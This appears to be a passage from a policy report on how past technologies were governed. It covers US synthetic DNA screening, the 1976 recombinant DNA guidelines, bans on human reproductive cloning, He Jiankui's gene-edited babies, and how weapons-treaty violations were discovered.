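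The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who takes federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from a certified supplier. The supplier must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has tested. It must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratories can also make DNA on benchtop machines. Except for limited offline use, new machines will have to block any job that approved software has not authorised. Violators can lose their federal funding at once and remain ineligible for it for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

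Screening resembles mass surveillance in one respect, because it checks every order whether or not there is any reason to suspect the buyer. But it covers a single specialised product that few people buy. This makes it closer to an export licence than to a wiretap, though the benchtop machines move the check inside the laboratory.

The largest gap is that the American policy applies only to people with federal funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no such funding. Many suppliers will probably screen everyone anyway, but a firm that sells only to private buyers saves money by not screening. Two bills in Congress would cover every supplier. Large DNA companies support such a law, partly because they are tired of competing with firms that skip the checks. Scientists and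 former officials also called for one in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Rules are weaker abroad. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and a bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, although some of its biggest suppliers say they screen. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Those 69 include many of the largest firms, so they handle much more than 10 per cent of orders, but a malicious buyer can still order from a supplier that does not screen.

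American rules may reach some of these suppliers indirectly. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and a foreign company that wants those customers has to meet their conditions. This has little effect on firms that sell only locally.

Suppliers that do screen may also miss dangerous orders. In one test, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium. Each supplier sees only its own orders. Software that looks for resemblance to known germs can also miss a sequence that an AI system has redesigned. Suppliers have updated their software since researchers demonstrated this, but Zakaria and colleagues say that short redesigned fragments remain difficult to detect.

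Specialists in the United States cautiously welcomed the new policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, said it would make misuse harder but found some of its key wording vague. Drew Endy doubted that the standards agency would get enough money to do its part on time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back. She added that scientists can alter existing organisms without ordering a synthetic genome, and she wanted more spent on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in both natural and deliberate epidemics.

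## Funding conditions and professional norms: recombinant DNA research

The new American policy on synthetic DNA relies on the threat of losing federal research money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, used the same threat in 1976 to control recombinant DNA research (gene splicing). Like the technologies that worried Joy, gene splicing needed no rare material, and thousands of laboratories soon learned to use it.

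### What people feared

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. In a recombinant DNA experiment, a scientist cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, inserts a piece of DNA from another species, and puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the plasmid every time it divides. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the added piece is usually one gene or less, so the result is still almost entirely a bacterium.

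In 1970 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, proposed an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Pollack worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. Berg dropped the experiment, but by 1973 other scientists had a much easier method that worked with DNA from almost any organism. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists the dangers that people discussed, including gut bacteria that cause cancer, microbes that resist drugs, and new plant diseases. Nobody had evidence for or against any of these outcomes.

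### From a letter to a set of rules

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter in three leading journals. The letter asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until the hazards were better understood, asked NIH to write guidelines, and called for an international conference.

The letter had no legal force, but nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a presidential bioethics commission in 1997. Private companies stopped too. Johnson, a research executive at the drug company Eli Lilly, later wrote that the company halted its work until after the conference. The signatories were among the most respected people in a small field, and they were asking their colleagues to wait for months, not to give up the technique.

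About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They recommended that most experiments go ahead with precautions and that the most worrying ones wait. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind, voted against the final statement, as did Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the recombinant DNA method. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met within a day of the conference and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work. NIH issued the full guidelines in the summer of 1976.

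The scientists had hoped to reassure the public, but newspapers that had mostly ignored the subject ran frightening headlines, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. From then on, scientists knew that if they did not follow their own rules, Congress might write rules for them.

### How the guidelines worked

The guidelines banned some experiments outright. For the rest, they specified how secure the laboratory had to be and how feeble the bacteria had to be. Laboratories came in four levels of physical containment:

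| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory, so that germs do not drift out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through built-in gloves, with further barriers around them |

Biological containment meant using bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. Most experiments used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. For riskier work, scientists had to use further weakened versions, such as ones that needed nutrients that are scarce in nature. NIH had to certify these bacteria and the plasmids that went into them before use.

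Physical and biological containment multiply each other's effect. Suppose bacteria escape in one experiment out of 10,000, and the escaped bacteria have a one in a million chance of surviving outside. The chance that an experiment releases bacteria that survive is then

1/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 10 billion.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why using weakened bacteria was a good idea. Even if a careless laboratory let bacteria out every time, their chance of survival would be only one in a million. Weakened bacteria reduce the harm a violation can do, so enforcement does not have to be as strict. They offer no protection against someone who wants to cause harm, because that person would choose a stronger strain.

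Responsibility for enforcing the guidelines fell first to the scientist, then to a biosafety committee at each institution, and only then to NIH. The penalty for breaking them was the loss of NIH money. For the riskiest 15 to 20 per cent of experiments, the institution had to send NIH a document describing the work and certifying that it followed the guidelines. From 1978 each local committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution, and its minutes were open to the public.

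At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but other federal agencies soon adopted them. According to the National Academies, they eventually covered every institution with any federal funding. This made funding the means of enforcement. A biologist could get enzymes and plasmids from a colleague, but few could run a university laboratory for long without a federal grant. Universities could lose grants too, which gave them a reason to check on their own staff.

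### Four cases

The best-known violation took place in early 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco, where the researcher Axel Ullrich put the rat insulin gene into a new plasmid called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had approved the plasmid in January, but the director had not yet certified it. Ullrich had heard of the approval by telephone through another laboratory and apparently thought it was enough. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with a different gene.

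Cook-Deegan reports that Ullrich learned of the problem at a laboratory meeting on 4 February but did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March, after the head of his department had discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and in May the laboratory announced its success without mentioning the first attempt. The public found out on 30 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, published the story. According to The Harvard Crimson (1977), the researchers said they had destroyed the bacteria as soon as they realised their error, but this doesn't fit Cook-Deegan's dates.

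The university and NIH both investigated, but neither punished anyone. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case between the university and Eli Lilly relied on facts that both investigations had missed. The violation had not endangered anyone. NIH certified pBR322 in July 1977, and the plasmid was safer than the one Ullrich had replaced it with.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had helped write the guidelines, although he called the dangers "imaginary". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, requested his papers under the Freedom of Information Act and discovered that NIH had no agreement on file for his experiments. NIH held up his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They found that he had followed the safety rules and that the missing agreement was a bureaucratic muddle, for which they shared the blame. But he had misled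 Harvard's biosafety committee to try to get his laboratory approved sooner.

Samuel Kennedy, of the University of California, San Diego, admitted in August 1980 that he had accidentally cloned the wrong virus, in violation of the guidelines. His own students were probably the first to raise questions, since Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1981 that this happened in an unnamed case with a matching date. The university suspended Kennedy for one day, but it did so after a bottle of vaccine virus was stolen from the laboratory and lifted the suspension once the building was secure, according to The Michigan Daily's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980). He seems to have left that autumn, when a magazine ran the headline *Gene-Splicer Quits UCSD*.

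Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules in July 1980, when he gave cells carrying recombinant DNA to a patient in Israel and another in Italy. Both had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. His university's ethics board had rejected the experiment, and the *Los Angeles Times* made it public that October. NIH could still hold him to its guidelines for work done abroad, because they covered any use of DNA made with federal money. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* records that Cline defended himself by pointing to his rare combination of skills, adding "I must be unique".

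He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to every application for NIH funding. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to his reputation hurt him most, and molecular biologists still remembered it in the 1990s. Scientists reacted similarly in 2018 to He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of embryos that became children.

The penalties did not match the offences very well. Thomas had followed the safety rules but waited five months for his money, while the San Francisco laboratory broke them and lost nothing. NIH took intent into account, which is reasonable, but a researcher in 1978 could not have predicted the penalty for a violation.

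### How many violations went unnoticed

The Office of Technology Assessment counted three known violations by 1981 and declined to draw a firm conclusion from so few. The low count could mean either that the system was working or that people were not reporting what they saw. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found sloppy habits and wrote that among the younger researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". According to a 1978 Senate report, most scientists had followed the guidelines conscientiously, but some had relied on their own judgement instead.

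Competition gave laboratories a strong reason to cut corners, because the first to clone an important gene could expect fame and a patent. But it also meant that rivals knew how long the work should take. After the San Francisco story broke, other scientists asked how the group had finished so quickly under such strict rules.

If 1,000 laboratories did this work and three broke the rules, 99.7 per cent obeyed them. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, and hidden violations would lower that share. Merkle thought that even 99.99 per cent would be a failure. He might be right about a technology that could start a plague, but 99.7 per cent was more than enough for these bacteria, which turned out to be harmless.

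### Beyond the reach of grants

The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Critics had pointed this out at a public hearing before NIH issued the guidelines, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover industry, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA. The members disagreed about the details, and none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

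In 1979, NIH's advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support compulsory rules for everyone. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, instead chose a voluntary scheme, which began in 1980. Companies could register their biosafety committees with NIH and ask for advice. By 1983, 51 companies had registered. Some also asked permission to grow large batches of bacteria that made human insulin or growth hormone, though NIH could not have punished them for going ahead without it. Patricia King, a lawyer on the advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because NIH appeared to endorse projects it had no power to control.

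The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the guidelines, but this is weak reassurance because hardly anyone was checking. Companies did have their own reasons to follow the guidelines. An accident could have brought lawsuits, and a scandal might have revived the bills in Congress. University scientists feared this too. Cook-Deegan thinks that most of them obeyed at first because they took the hazards seriously, and later because they realised that a breach could lose the public's trust for the whole field. Each laboratory therefore had a reason to care whether the others complied.

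Some local governments regulated recombinant DNA research without waiting for Congress. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions, and the council passed this into law in February 1977. The city set up its own biohazards committee and inspected laboratories. Several other towns, New York State and Maryland also passed laws.

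Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* cites Cambridge as evidence that scientists' self-policing was only a small part of how society controlled the technique. The law did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. But companies might have gone to the next town if Cambridge's rules had been much stricter than the rules there.

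Other countries wrote their own rules, often taking NIH's into account. Britain set up a national advisory group, and from 1978 it required both public and private laboratories to notify the authorities before starting recombinant DNA work. This extended regulation to private laboratories, which Congress had not done in the United States, and it needed no surveillance of the public.

A refusal to fund research can widen the gap in oversight, because scientists who cannot get a grant have nothing to lose by ignoring the funder's conditions. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the American government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation and much research on fetuses. Scientists generally respected this, but the work continued in private clinics funded by patients' fees. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment observed that the government had thereby given up its most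 direct influence over the field.

### Restraint or a short delay

The complete moratorium on Berg's list of experiments lasted about seven months, and the final guidelines appeared less than two years after his letter. In June 1977 experts at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. In December 1978 NIH lowered the safety requirements for most experiments and exempted some entirely. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, European scientific bodies had worked with NIH to relax the rules. The new version suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

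NIH then loosened the guidelines every few months. In November 1980 it stopped collecting the documents on riskier experiments, which ended most central monitoring. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant bacteria in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported no actual hazard.

The early caution may have been partly due to the makeup of the advisory committee that drafted the guidelines, which originally had no specialists in epidemiology or infectious disease. Johnson thought that consulting such specialists inevitably led NIH to relax the rules. But in 1974 nobody could have known whether the caution was necessary without doing the experiments.

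For most of the work, then, this was a delay. It is decent evidence that scientists will wait a year or two to do experiments they badly want to do, without anyone watching them closely. But these scientists expected to get the technique back, and they did. Cook-Deegan suspects that they would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome or had weaker scientific support. This case does not show whether they would have kept obeying for decades while the benefits of the technique grew.

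### Dangerous pathogens and mirror life

The Trump administration has returned to using funding to restrict biology. The May 2025 order that replaced the rules on synthetic DNA also directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives germs new abilities, such as spreading more easily. It let agencies treat a scientist's violation as the university's own, which gives universities a strong reason to monitor their scientists, as in 1976.

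The detailed policy came out on 28 July 2026. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said it contained the first "explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research" (quoted in Salgado, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, 2026). The government will not fund seven kinds of experiment, including making a germ more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, and reviving extinct germs such as the 1918 influenza virus. Violators can lose their federal money and get no new life-science grants for five years, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

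An independent board will take over the review of borderline projects from the agencies that fund them. This addresses an old weakness in having funders do the review, because NIH exists to promote research, and in 1980 its director said publicly that it must avoid becoming a regulator.

Critics mainly complain that the policy is vague. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear it will complicate matters. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, told Huxiu's source that it could be both too loose and too strict. Gronvall thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until late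 November, to publish their own instructions.

The 1976 guidelines banned a few experiments and set conditions for the rest, and over time NIH allowed most of the banned ones under conditions too. The 2026 policy has more outright refusals, so it risks repeating what happened with fertility research. The White House would need a new law to cover privately funded work.

NIH is also rethinking the 1976 guidelines. They apply to experiments based on the use of recombinant DNA, so they can cover harmless work and miss dangerous work that does not use it. In 2025 NIH began a review meant to tie oversight more closely to risk, and it now requires local biosafety committees to post their minutes online.

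One of the seven forbidden subjects is mirror life, which does not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things can have left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite one. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned about mirror bacteria in *Science*. They asked their colleagues not to build them unless strong evidence showed that it was safe, and asked funders not to pay for the work. Like Berg's letter, the appeal came from people able to do the work, before anyone was hurt. But Berg wanted a pause while scientists studied the risk, whereas the 38 scientists would accept a permanent halt.

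No government has passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage. Holding back is easy for now, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium and few people would profit from one. Restraint was harder for scientists cloning genes in the 1970s, who were close to producing insulin, a profitable drug.

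## Criminal law and medical licensing: human reproductive cloning

Few people have reason to want a cloned child, just as few have reason to want a mirror bacterium. Governments nevertheless moved quickly to ban reproductive cloning, which means producing a baby with the same genes as another person. By 2007, the United Nations University counted more than 50 countries with laws against it, and nobody has verified the birth of a human clone. The laws may be only part of the reason, because cloning a person would also be extremely difficult and dangerous.

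### Eggs, a laboratory and a womb

Dolly the sheep, born near Edinburgh in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute used a method called nuclear transfer. A technician removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA, from an unfertilised egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal being copied. An electric pulse starts the egg dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it. After some days, the embryo goes into the womb of a surrogate mother. The Roslin team began with 277 eggs, transferred 29 embryos to 13 ewes, and got one lamb.

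Human eggs are harder to get. A woman has to take hormones, and a doctor then collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs at a time, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). At the Roslin team's success rate, one birth would take the eggs from 14 to 28 collections. The project would also need an embryologist who can remove a nucleus without destroying the egg, a clinic willing to transfer the embryos, and women willing to carry them. In many countries the clinic needs a licence and its doctors can be struck off. A would-be cloner therefore has to recruit several people who would be risking their careers, and any of them might reveal the project.

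The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk used more than 2,000 human eggs trying to obtain stem cells from cloned embryos, and fabricated the successes he published in *Science* in 2004 and 2005. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon obtained such cells in 2013. Since then, skilled laboratories have known how to make cloned human embryos, which is the first half of reproductive cloning.

### An American ban without a criminal law

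On 4 March 1997, within two weeks of the news about Dolly, President Clinton banned federal spending on human cloning. He explained in his *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) that existing limits on embryo research did not cover every agency or explicitly cover embryos meant for implantation. He could not ban private funding himself, so he asked companies, universities and foundations for a voluntary moratorium. He said that biotechnology companies seemed "glad that we called" (White House, *Remarks by the President on Cloning*, 1997). Three weeks later their trade association, BIO, wrote to support the moratorium (*Support of Voluntary Moratorium*, 1997), which was presumably easy for firms that had no plans to clone humans.

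In June 1997, Clinton's bioethics commission recommended a federal ban on cloning a person, mainly because of the physical risk to the child. The House passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but they also covered cloning embryos for research, and the Senate never passed them. Several states have their own bans, but no federal law makes cloning a person a crime.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) filled part of the gap. In January 1998, after the Chicago physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone people, the agency declared that it already had authority over such attempts. FDA's *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998) told hospital ethics boards that anyone who wanted to try must first apply for permission to test a new drug. The agency would refuse while "major unresolved safety questions" remained. According to Seachrist in BioWorld, BIO's president, Carl Feldbaum, agreed, arguing that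 replacing an egg's nucleus went well beyond the "minimal manipulation" of cells that the FDA left alone.

Lawyers were less sure of the FDA's authority. Price (1998), in *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?*, questioned whether any existing statute gave the agency this power. The Center for Genetics and Society (CGS), a Californian advocacy group, points out that the FDA must judge safety and effectiveness and may not consider ethics. If someone showed that cloning was safe, the agency would have no grounds to refuse it. Some senators still cited the FDA's claim of authority in 1998 as a reason to postpone a law.

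The FDA did very little monitoring, and people who planned to clone a human being tended to announce it. The agency sent its 1998 letter because of press reports that scientists were considering cloning people, and it later sent reminders for the same reason (FDA, 2001).

### Europe's protocol and Britain's 19 days

In January 1998, 19 countries signed the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, the first binding international ban on human cloning. It forbids any attempt to produce a person "genetically identical" to someone else, alive or dead. The Council of Europe defined "identical" as having the same nuclear genes, because a clone also gets a little DNA from the egg. The protocol took effect in March 2001. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 24 countries as having ratified it and nine, including France and Italy, as having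 only signed. The protocol has no inspectors and relies on national law.

Britain did not sign because it had not joined the parent convention, according to Laurance in The Independent. It already licensed fertility clinics under a 1990 act, and the licensing authority could refuse any application to clone a baby. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, then argued in court that the act did not cover clones because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. The High Court agreed on 15 November 2001. Klotzko explained in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain* that the ruling removed both the basis for allowing research on cloned embryos and the means of forbidding cloned babies.

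The UK Parliament passed an emergency law, the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, within 19 days of the High Court's ruling. Anyone who placed in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" could go to prison for ten years. The offence covered the transfer to the womb, which needs a doctor and a patient, but not laboratory research. Higher courts later reversed the ruling. In 2009 a broader rule replaced the emergency law. Clinics may now transfer only a "permitted embryo", which comes from an egg and a sperm and has unaltered DNA, except in treatments that prevent mitochondrial disease. The rule therefore forbids gene-edited babies as well as clones. Some Australian states also ban both, including New South Wales in its *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003*.

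### The treaty that almost everyone wanted

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and hardly any government opposed banning it. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban therapeutic cloning too, in which scientists make cloned embryos for their stem cells and never implant them. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to put off the debate, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

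The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in March 2005, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain, China, India and France voted against it while repeating that they opposed reproductive cloning (United Nations, 2005). Singapore's delegate said countries were still unanimous on that point. Nearly all governments supported a ban on reproductive cloning alone, but they lost the chance of a treaty by trying for a wider ban.

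### Announcements without babies

Clonaid was a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity. In 2001 FDA investigators visited its laboratory in West Virginia, where a former state legislator was paying the company to clone his dead baby son. Brigitte Boisselier, who ran Clonaid, agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States. On 27 December 2002 she announced that a cloned girl called Eve had been born in another country. Michael Guillen, a television journalist, arranged for independent scientists to compare the DNA of the child and the mother, but Clonaid never gave them access to the family. Guillen gave up within days and said the affair might be a hoax.

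Panayiotis Zavos, a reproductive physiologist in Kentucky, and Severino Antinori, a fertility doctor in Rome, announced in early 2001 that they would clone children for infertile couples. Italian medical officials warned Antinori that he could lose his right to practise. The two men later fell out. In 2002 Antinori claimed that a patient was pregnant with a clone, but he never produced evidence. Zavos told reporters in 2004 that he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, and in 2009 that he had transferred 11 embryos to four women. By his own account, none of them had a baby. The journal *Archives of Andrology* published his report of one four-cell cloned embryo.

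Nobody had to disprove these claims, because a DNA test would settle one in a few days and other scientists could ignore anyone who refused the test. People still make inaccurate claims about cloning. In July 2026 the longevity promoter Bryan Johnson said that he had cloned himself as a newborn. Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*, found that he had actually had some of his cells turned into stem cells.

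### What held people back

In 2018 a team in Shanghai led by Qiang Sun and Mu-ming Poo reported in *Cell* the first monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer. Their results are the best available guide to what would happen if women carried cloned embryos.

| Source of the copied cells | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A macaque fetus | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
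| Adult macaques | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |

Anyone copying a living adult would be in the position of the second row. A doctor with the same results in women would have about 20 lost pregnancies and two dead babies to explain, and no surviving child. The monkeys may have been unlucky. If the true chance of a healthy baby were 7 per cent per surrogate, there would still be a chance of

0.93⁴² ≈ 5%

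that 42 surrogates would produce none. Even at that optimistic rate, a cloner would need about 14 surrogates for each healthy child. The odds may improve, since the same institute reported a healthy cloned rhesus monkey in 2024 after replacing the cells that form the placenta.

Demand for human reproductive cloning is weak. Infertile couples can usually use donated eggs or sperm, which are cheaper and far safer. But some people want a copy of someone they have lost, as Clonaid's client in West Virginia did. American pet owners pay around $50,000 for a cloned dog, and that business survives partly because surrogate dogs, rather than the owners' pets, go through the failed pregnancies.

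The laws did not stop the people most determined to clone a child, who said they would work in countries without bans. The laws and other scientists' disapproval probably did more to deter the few embryologists skilled enough to succeed. Zavos and Boisselier had to work without those embryologists. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study of older technologies, argues that shared norms matter but that effective systems mostly focus on controlling physical assets. Cloning fits this fairly well because it physically requires eggs and surrogates, which are hard to obtain in secret.

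All of these factors worked against cloning, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The lack of human clones is therefore poor evidence that a criminal ban would stop people with a strong motive and a working method.

### He Jiankui

Gene editing is a partial test, because it is much easier than cloning. An embryologist can inject CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, into an egg along with the sperm. The rest of the procedure is ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

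He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He tried to disable *CCR5*, a gene whose protein the virus uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. Clinics can already wash sperm to avoid passing on the virus, so the procedure had little medical purpose. Twin girls were born in autumn 2018, and a third child followed in 2019.

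Almost every scientific body that had considered the question thought it premature to start a pregnancy with gene-edited embryos, and Chinese health ministry rules forbade it, though with no clear criminal penalty. Provincial investigators later found that He Jiankui had evaded the checks by forging an ethics approval and having other people take blood tests in place of the fathers, who had HIV and were therefore barred from IVF under Chinese rules. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello objected privately but did not alert the authorities.

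The public found out on 25 November 2018, when Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* published a story based on documents he had found in China's public register of clinical trials. The Associated Press, which He Jiankui had briefed in advance, published its own story within hours. He Jiankui posted videos announcing the births and defended his work on 28 November at a scientific summit in Hong Kong. Because he wanted credit for the work, he could not have kept it secret for long. China watched its citizens more closely than most countries did, but its officials appear to have opened an investigation only after the press reports.

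He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. The charge was illegal medical practice, since none of the three was a licensed doctor. Medical licensing rules had not stopped him, but prosecutors could charge him with breaking them. In 2021 China made implanting an edited or cloned embryo in a person a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

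Norms and licensing did not stop one ambitious scientist with a workable method. They may have stopped others, as nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in the eight years since.

### The embryo-editing companies

In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and none that expressly allowed them. Three American start-ups emerged in 2025 hoping to change this. Palmgren (2025), in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, noted that two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had not said which diseases they would target or which techniques they would use. Preventive's co-founder, Lucas Harrington, told NPR (2025) that avoiding the subject had meant "burying our head in the sand". Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive has promised to publish its findings and to hold off on clinical trials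 until the method is safe.

Manhattan Genomics and the third company, Bootstrap Bio, soon closed because of internal conflict and lack of money, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Manhattan's co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

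The main American barrier is a clause of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for roughly ten years. It stops the FDA from considering any trial with heritably edited embryos, and because a trial needs the FDA's permission, nobody can lawfully begin one. Congress has to renew the clause every year, and the spending bill for 2027 keeps it, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. Patents add a private barrier, because the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses important CRISPR tools, forbids its licensees to use them to make heritable changes in people.

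Companies can look for countries with looser rules, as the cloners did. Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap's co-founder talked about testing gene editing on adults in a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin has said it will operate only in the United States and follow U.S. law.

The medical need is small. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, though there may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa. At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist Max Berry said that the real use was enhancement, and that most people in the room wanted "a smarter baby". Many genes each affect intelligence slightly, so it is doubtful that anyone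 could deliver this. But a company could attract customers just by persuading parents that it can, and far more parents want clever children than clones.

Safety is still a serious obstacle. Editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and not others, and a clinic can remove only a few for testing. If a tenth of the cells carry a harmful error and the clinic tests five, the chance of missing it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Newer tools make fewer errors. In June 2026, Tangermann reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. As the method improves, safety will become a weaker reason for refusing permission, and Congress and other legislatures will have to decide whether they have other reasons to object to edited children.

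## How violations were discovered and punished

A reporter exposed He Jiankui's gene-editing of babies within weeks of the first births, while foreign governments took 16 years to learn the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme. The table lists the main known violations connected with the five bans. It includes He Jiankui's case because nobody is known to have produced a human clone. "Exposed" means the year outsiders first had strong evidence, which was often later than the first suspicion. Several starting dates are approximate.

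| Violation | Began | Exposed | Delay in years | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: first plutonium project | 1966 | 1976 | 10 | Inspection and intelligence |
| Taiwan: second plutonium project | About 1987 | 1988 | 1 | Informant |
| Iraq: secret uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspection after a lost war, helped by a defector |
| North Korea: undeclared plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Accounting mismatch |
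| Iran: secret uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | Exiled opposition group |
| Libya: centrifuges from Khan's network | 1997 | 2000 | 3 | Intelligence |
| Syria: secret nuclear reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Intelligence |
| Syria: undeclared chemical weapons | 2013 | 2014 | 1 | Inspection |
| Russia: Novichok agents | Unknown | 2018 | Unknown | The Salisbury poisoning |
| Soviet Union: germ weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | Defector |
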